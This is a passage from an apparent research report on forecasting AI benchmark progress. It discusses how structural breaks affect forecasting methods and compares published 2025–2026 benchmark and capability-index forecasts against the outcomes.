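How much past data a method uses affects how it responds to a break. In *SynForecast*, Sprangers, Challu and colleagues (2026) tested this on simulated monthly series with 144 observations each. They created two versions of every series, identical except that one had a single permanent jump of three times the series' typical standard deviation. Three methods then forecast the last 18 months of both versions.

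The seasonal naive method repeats the values of the last 12 months. The neural network uses the last 18 months as its input. Exponential smoothing uses the whole history but gives recent values more weight. The table gives the increase in scaled error that the jump caused. Without a jump, the errors were 1.01 for the seasonal naive method, 0.81 for exponential smoothing and 0.72 for the neural network.

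| Timing of the jump | Seasonal naive | Exponential smoothing | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months before the forecast | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| 18 months before | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| 6 months before | 1.14 | 0.15 | 1.39 |
| 1 month before | 1.62 | 1.44 | 1.90 |
| 6 months into the forecast period | 1.14 | 1.28 | 1.33 |

Using only recent data helps only once that data no longer includes the jump. Six months after the jump, the two methods that use only recent data had more than twice the error of exponential smoothing, which had almost adjusted to the new level. But exponential smoothing then had a slightly higher error than those two methods for years. None of the methods could predict a jump that came after the forecast.

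These series are far longer and more regular than a frontier series, and they contain jumps in level, not changes in slope. Six monthly observations take half a year to collect, but six new records on a benchmark may take much longer. The researchers work for the company that develops the software they used to create the series.

### Four remedies

A forecaster who suspects a break but can't date it can use a shorter window for every forecast. Some evidence from AI data favours this. When Ho and colleagues added data from before 2023, their forecast from September 2024 fell further below the actual results, though they tested only general capability, with a single cutoff. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also got better predictions from newer models than from older ones, but they were predicting missing scores. Zhang and colleagues fitted their compute curves to one period at a time but didn't test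 whether a longer window would have done better.

Discounting is a gentler option that gives scores less weight as they age. If the weight halves every six months, a two-year-old score counts a sixteenth as much as a new one. But even an endless series of quarterly scores would then determine the current level only about as precisely as six equally weighted scores. Exponential smoothing discounts old data in this way, and it beat a plain historical average in Thomas and colleagues' tests, though those tests used fixed models rather than record scores.

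An explicit break keeps the old data but lets the slope change at a particular date or for a particular type of model. Epoch AI tested both versions on its four measures. The version that estimates the date from the data can be used without hindsight, but fitting separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did better overall. A forecaster could also pool selectively, giving all benchmarks the same break date but each its own change in slope. With ten benchmarks and a few scores each, though, the estimates of those changes would be imprecise.

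Averaging forecasts requires the least knowledge of the break. Pesaran and Timmermann propose fitting the same model to windows of several lengths and averaging the forecasts, either with equal weights or with more weight on windows whose recent forecasts were accurate. They expect this to work better than a single window when breaks are fairly small. In later calculations for a random walk with a break, averaged forecasts also had a lower expected error than single-window forecasts, except when the break was very small.

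The example with one benchmark and quarterly scores shows why averaging works. The table gives the typical forecast error in logits nine months after the break, for a line through all the scores, a line through the scores since the break, and the average of the two forecasts.

| Change in the rate of progress | All scores | Scores since the break | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
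| Up by half | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Doubled | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.55 |

The average has the lowest error in both cases with a break, and adds little error when there is no break. This is partly because it has half the bias of the longer window and uses more data than the shorter one.

No published study appears to have tested averaging over windows on AI benchmark scores, or to have compared any of these remedies in pooled and separate forecasts for the same benchmarks. It is therefore still unknown whether pooling makes short windows as useful in practice as it does in the calculations above.

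## Forecasts checked against what happened

Unlike a backtest, a forecast published before the outcome cannot be adjusted to fit it. Few such forecasts of benchmark scores exist, and most are for the end of 2025.

### Who forecast what, and when

Pimpale and colleagues published their forecasts in early 2025, using models released up to December 2024. They predicted AI agents' scores for January 2026 on three benchmarks:

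- SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 programming problems from real software projects
- Cybench, which has 40 tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions
- RE-Bench, which has seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research

The score on RE-Bench is 0 for the code that the agent starts with and 1 for human experts.

The website AI Digest had already begun asking people to forecast what the best scores on five benchmarks would be at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, which analysed the results, 421 people took part, and most were early in their careers and expected fast progress. The researcher Ajeya Cotra, who came third, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she entered her forecasts on 13 December 2024.

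Survey respondents didn't all have the same information. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) notes that OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 while the survey was running. The announcement raised the best score on SWE-bench Verified from 55% to 71.7%, and on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath from 2% to 24%. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* counts 138 people who forecast before the announcement and 275 after it.

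A third set of forecasts comes from the website Metaculus, which asked the same questions. Only three or four people had answered each one by February 2025, so these figures are little more than individual opinions.

### The results

The table gives the forecasts and the best scores at the end of 2025. For SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, it uses Pimpale and colleagues' forecasts for agents with the best available tools.

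| Benchmark | Best score when the survey ran | Pimpale and colleagues | AI Digest median | Metaculus | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55%, then 71.7% | 87% | 88% | 77.3% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 66% | 62% | 62.3% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.60, then 0.61 | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.01 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | – | 60% | 52.3% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, then 24% | – | 40% | – | 40.7% |

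On SWE-bench Verified, the forecast by Pimpale and colleagues was 6 points too high and the survey median was 7 points too high. (The paper gives the forecast as 85% in one place, which would make the error 4 points.) Neither was much better than predicting no improvement on o3's score, which would have been 9 points too low. On Cybench, the two forecasts were 16 and 20 points too low, but predicting no improvement would have been 47 points too low.

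On RE-Bench, the survey median was almost exactly right, while the paper's forecast of 0.73 was 0.40 too low. Some of that error comes from differences in how the agents were run. The paper used data from METR, which had put little effort into getting the best out of the agents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored at most 0.51 in that data, compared with 0.61 in the survey's starting score.

One later forecast for SWE-bench Verified had a larger error, even though its makers knew o3's score. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, predicted 85% by mid-2025. The best score then was 74.5%, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026).

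### Forecasts without a comparable result

Pimpale and colleagues also forecast 54% on SWE-bench Verified and 55% on Cybench for agents with simple tools. Their agent had two command shells and a file editor, and it had to stop after 50 messages or 2 million tokens. Tools matter a great deal on SWE-bench Verified, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems with this agent and 62.2% with the best publicly known one.

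Nobody appears to have published results for the leading models of January 2026 with the same agent and limits. The record of 80.9% is 27 points above the 54% forecast, but better tools could account for much of the difference, so the gap is not a fair measure of the forecast's error.

Even the Cybench result isn't perfectly comparable. Under the survey's rules, as repeated in Manifold's *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?*, a system's score is the share of the original 40 tasks that it solves. But the reported score of 82% would equal 32.8 tasks, so it must be an average over several attempts or leave out some tasks.

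The paper's date forecasts had wide ranges. The central forecast for an RE-Bench score of 1 was December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Agents passed that score by the end of 2025, about a year before the central date but within the interval. Because the interval spans nearly eight years, this result is only weak evidence that the method's uncertainty estimates are accurate.

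### Why the survey did well and badly

Epoch AI read the explanations that a few dozen respondents gave for their Cybench forecasts. Some hadn't extrapolated the existing trend and expected the tasks to be hard. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test. The starting score may also have been out of date, since *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) mentions a US government evaluation that the organisers didn't know about during the survey. But failing to extrapolate can't fully explain the low forecasts, because Pimpale and colleagues did extrapolate and their forecasts were also far too low.

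The combined FrontierMath median of 40% was accurate partly by luck, because the errors of two groups of forecasts partly cancelled. The median of forecasts made before the o3 announcement was about 30% below the eventual result, and the median of those made afterwards was about 10% above it.

Respondents could also give 80% intervals. For the five benchmarks, the share of intervals that contained the result was:

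| Benchmark | Intervals | Share containing the result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 146 | 87.0% |
| RE-Bench | 149 | 86.6% |
| OSWorld | 127 | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 132 | 76.5% |
| Cybench | 130 | 70.0% |

The average is 81%, very close to the target. That is encouraging, but the 684 intervals concern only five outcomes, all from the same year, so they provide much less evidence than 684 independent intervals would.

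### When the test changes or turns out to be faulty

Forecasters and evaluators may disagree about what counts as a perfect score. In its analysis of the survey, Epoch AI found it slightly puzzling that SWE-bench Verified scores had stopped near 80%. It doubted that faulty problems were the reason, because earlier studies suggested that only 5–10% of the benchmark's problems had errors.

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. According to Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), at least 82 of them (59.4%), or 16% of the benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. If no model could pass those problems, the highest achievable score would be about 84%. The scores of 87% and 88% that were forecast would then have been impossible, and the record of 80.9% would have been 97% of the maximum.

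In that case, the forecasts were too high because of the benchmark, and the overestimate doesn't show that models improved more slowly than expected. However, 84% can't be a strict limit, because Epoch AI found that models had collectively solved 87% of the problems. Models must therefore sometimes pass the faulty tests, perhaps by chance or because they saw the original solutions in training. OpenAI's audit found that frontier models had seen some of the problems. Because faulty tests would lower scores and this exposure would raise them, we can't tell how large the forecasting error would have been on a sound benchmark.

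FrontierMath may have had a similar limit. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* gives a 43% error rate for the three easier tiers, which may have kept scores there to 57% at most, however capable the model. Epoch AI's analysis describes 75% as a forecast that had seemed reasonable for the end of 2025, and instead attributes the miss to misjudging the problems' difficulty and reacting too strongly to o3. The starting score of about 24% for o3 was also not comparable with the result, because it came from OpenAI, while the survey used Epoch AI's results for the outcome. Epoch AI's own tests gave o3 at most 18.7%.

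An update in July 2025, during the forecast period, altered most of OSWorld's tasks, and about 10% of the tasks depend on live web pages, which can change. Evaluators also revised the outcome from 66.3% to 72.6% after Epoch AI had published its analysis. The revision raised the survey median's error from 6 to 13 points.

The final RE-Bench score covers only five of the seven problems. The estimated maximum score ranges from 1.25 to 2.53 across problems and averages 1.82 over all seven. The average maximum for five problems could be anywhere from 1.54 to 2.03, depending on which five are used. A score of 1.13 on five problems could therefore correspond to a noticeably different score on all seven. Pimpale and colleagues assumed a maximum of 1.67, which also affects their forecast.

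Forecasters can limit these problems by specifying the test version, the tools and the source of the result in advance. If faults emerge later, they can report the forecast error on both the original and the corrected scores.

### The capability scale in 2026

Ho and colleagues also made a forecast by extending their estimated growth rate of 0.55 units a year, which gave about 4.4 units by October 2028. They explain that their data ended on 17 November 2025, one day before Google released Gemini 3 Pro, so every record from then on is a fair test of the forecast.

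Epoch AI's Capabilities Index uses a different unit. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the index is a linear rescaling that gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. Ho and colleagues put these models at 1.81 and 2.65 units, so one unit is worth

$$\frac{150-130}{2.65-1.81} = 23.8 \text{ points}$$

The forecast of 0.55 units a year is then 13.1 points a year, and its 95% interval is 10.7 to 16.0 points.

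The conversion is approximate. Epoch AI now fits the index with a different statistical method, and *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* includes a comment that the 150 points originally referred to GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting, while the 2.65 is for the high setting. But the other 15 models that Ho and colleagues list all convert to within 2.5 points of their current index values.

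A second way to convert the forecast uses METR's time horizon. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, 5 points on the index corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon at launch. Ho and colleagues' relation between capability and time horizon implies 2.9 doublings a year, or about 15 points a year.

The table starts from GPT-5 in August 2025, adds 13.1 points a year, and compares the result with the records in Epoch AI's data from 1 September 2026.

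| Record-setting model | Release date | Forecast | Index | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.7 | 153.1 | −0.6 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 154.5 | 155.1 | +0.6 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 156.5 | 156.2 | −0.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 157.5 | 158.6 | +1.0 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 159.3 | 161.7 | +2.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 161.0 | 162.5 | +1.5 |

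The forecast was quite accurate, though slightly too low from March onwards. If it had assumed growth of 15 points a year, it would have been almost exactly right in June. A forecast of no change from GPT-5's score would have been 12.5 points too low by then.

The table omits a short stall in the record. By 1 September the forecast had reached 164.0, but no model had beaten Claude Fable 5. GPT-6 Astra set a new record of 167 two days later, according to Epoch AI's page *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026). That was about 3 points above the forecast.

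Revisions to past scores affect the comparison as much as the forecast errors do. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI Confirms GPT-5.5 Pro at ECI 159* reported the model's initial score as 159. The forecast of 159.3 nearly matched that score but was 2.4 points below Epoch AI's later estimate of 161.7. A fair test should use one edition of the index throughout, as the table does, though the forecast itself still came from an older edition.

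The test was also fairly easy. The pace has hardly changed since September 2024, so any method that used data from after that date would probably have done well.

Accuracy on this scale doesn't guarantee accurate benchmark scores either. Epoch AI gives the programming test WeirdML a slope of 0.08 logits per index point and the puzzle test ARC-AGI a slope of 0.21. Near a score of 50%, an error of 1.5 index points therefore becomes an error of 3 percentage points on WeirdML and 8 on ARC-AGI. These figures exclude any error in the slopes and any unusual strength or weakness of the next leading model.

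A further test is due at the end of 2026. Extending Ho and colleagues' rate gives an index record of about 168, and Epoch AI's newer trend line gives 170, with a 90% interval of 166 to 176 for the next record-setting model. In April 2026, traders in Manifold's market *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* expected a higher record, with a median of about 174. The market's rules allow the organisers to adjust the result or the question if Epoch AI changes what the scores mean.

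### Separate trends for the same targets

None of these forecasts settles whether pooled or separate methods are better. The survey collected personal judgments, and the capability projection didn't predict individual benchmarks. The forecasts by Pimpale and colleagues used the Arena route, which doesn't pool benchmark scores. No one appears to have published a separate-trend forecast for the same benchmark, tools and date either.

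However, Pimpale and colleagues list the scores behind their simple-tool and RE-Bench forecasts, so we can calculate what separate trends would have predicted. For the table, we drew straight lines through the logits of the record scores and extended them to 1 January 2026. For RE-Bench, we used the paper's maximum of 1.67.

| Benchmark | Records | Separate trend | Published two-step forecast | Result |
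|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, simple tools | 5 | 57% | 54% | none with the same tools |
| Cybench, simple tools | 4 | 36% | 55% | none with the same tools |
| RE-Bench | 4 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 1.13 |

On SWE-bench Verified, the two methods almost agree. On Cybench, they seem to differ by 19 points, but this gap depends on how we fit the separate trend. Minimising squared errors in percentages instead of logits raises the separate forecast from 36% to 57%, because it gives less weight to the earliest, near-zero scores. With so few records, the fitting method matters as much as the choice between separate and two-step forecasts.

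Only RE-Bench has a result to compare, and the separate trend was closer there, with an error of 0.15 compared with 0.40. Changing the fitting method in the same way hardly affects it.

A possible reason is that the second step uses a curve through all the models, so it predicts the score of a typical model with a given Arena rating, while the separate trend follows the record-holders. In the paper's data, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had almost the same rating (1285 and 1284), but GPT-4o scored 0.36 on RE-Bench and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.51. Versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet set the last two records.

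This is still only one comparison, and we made it knowing the result. The separate trend is also very uncertain, because it extrapolates more than a year ahead from four records from a single year. Its forecast plus or minus one standard error ranges from 0.78 to 1.16, so the two-step forecast of 0.73 is only slightly below that range.
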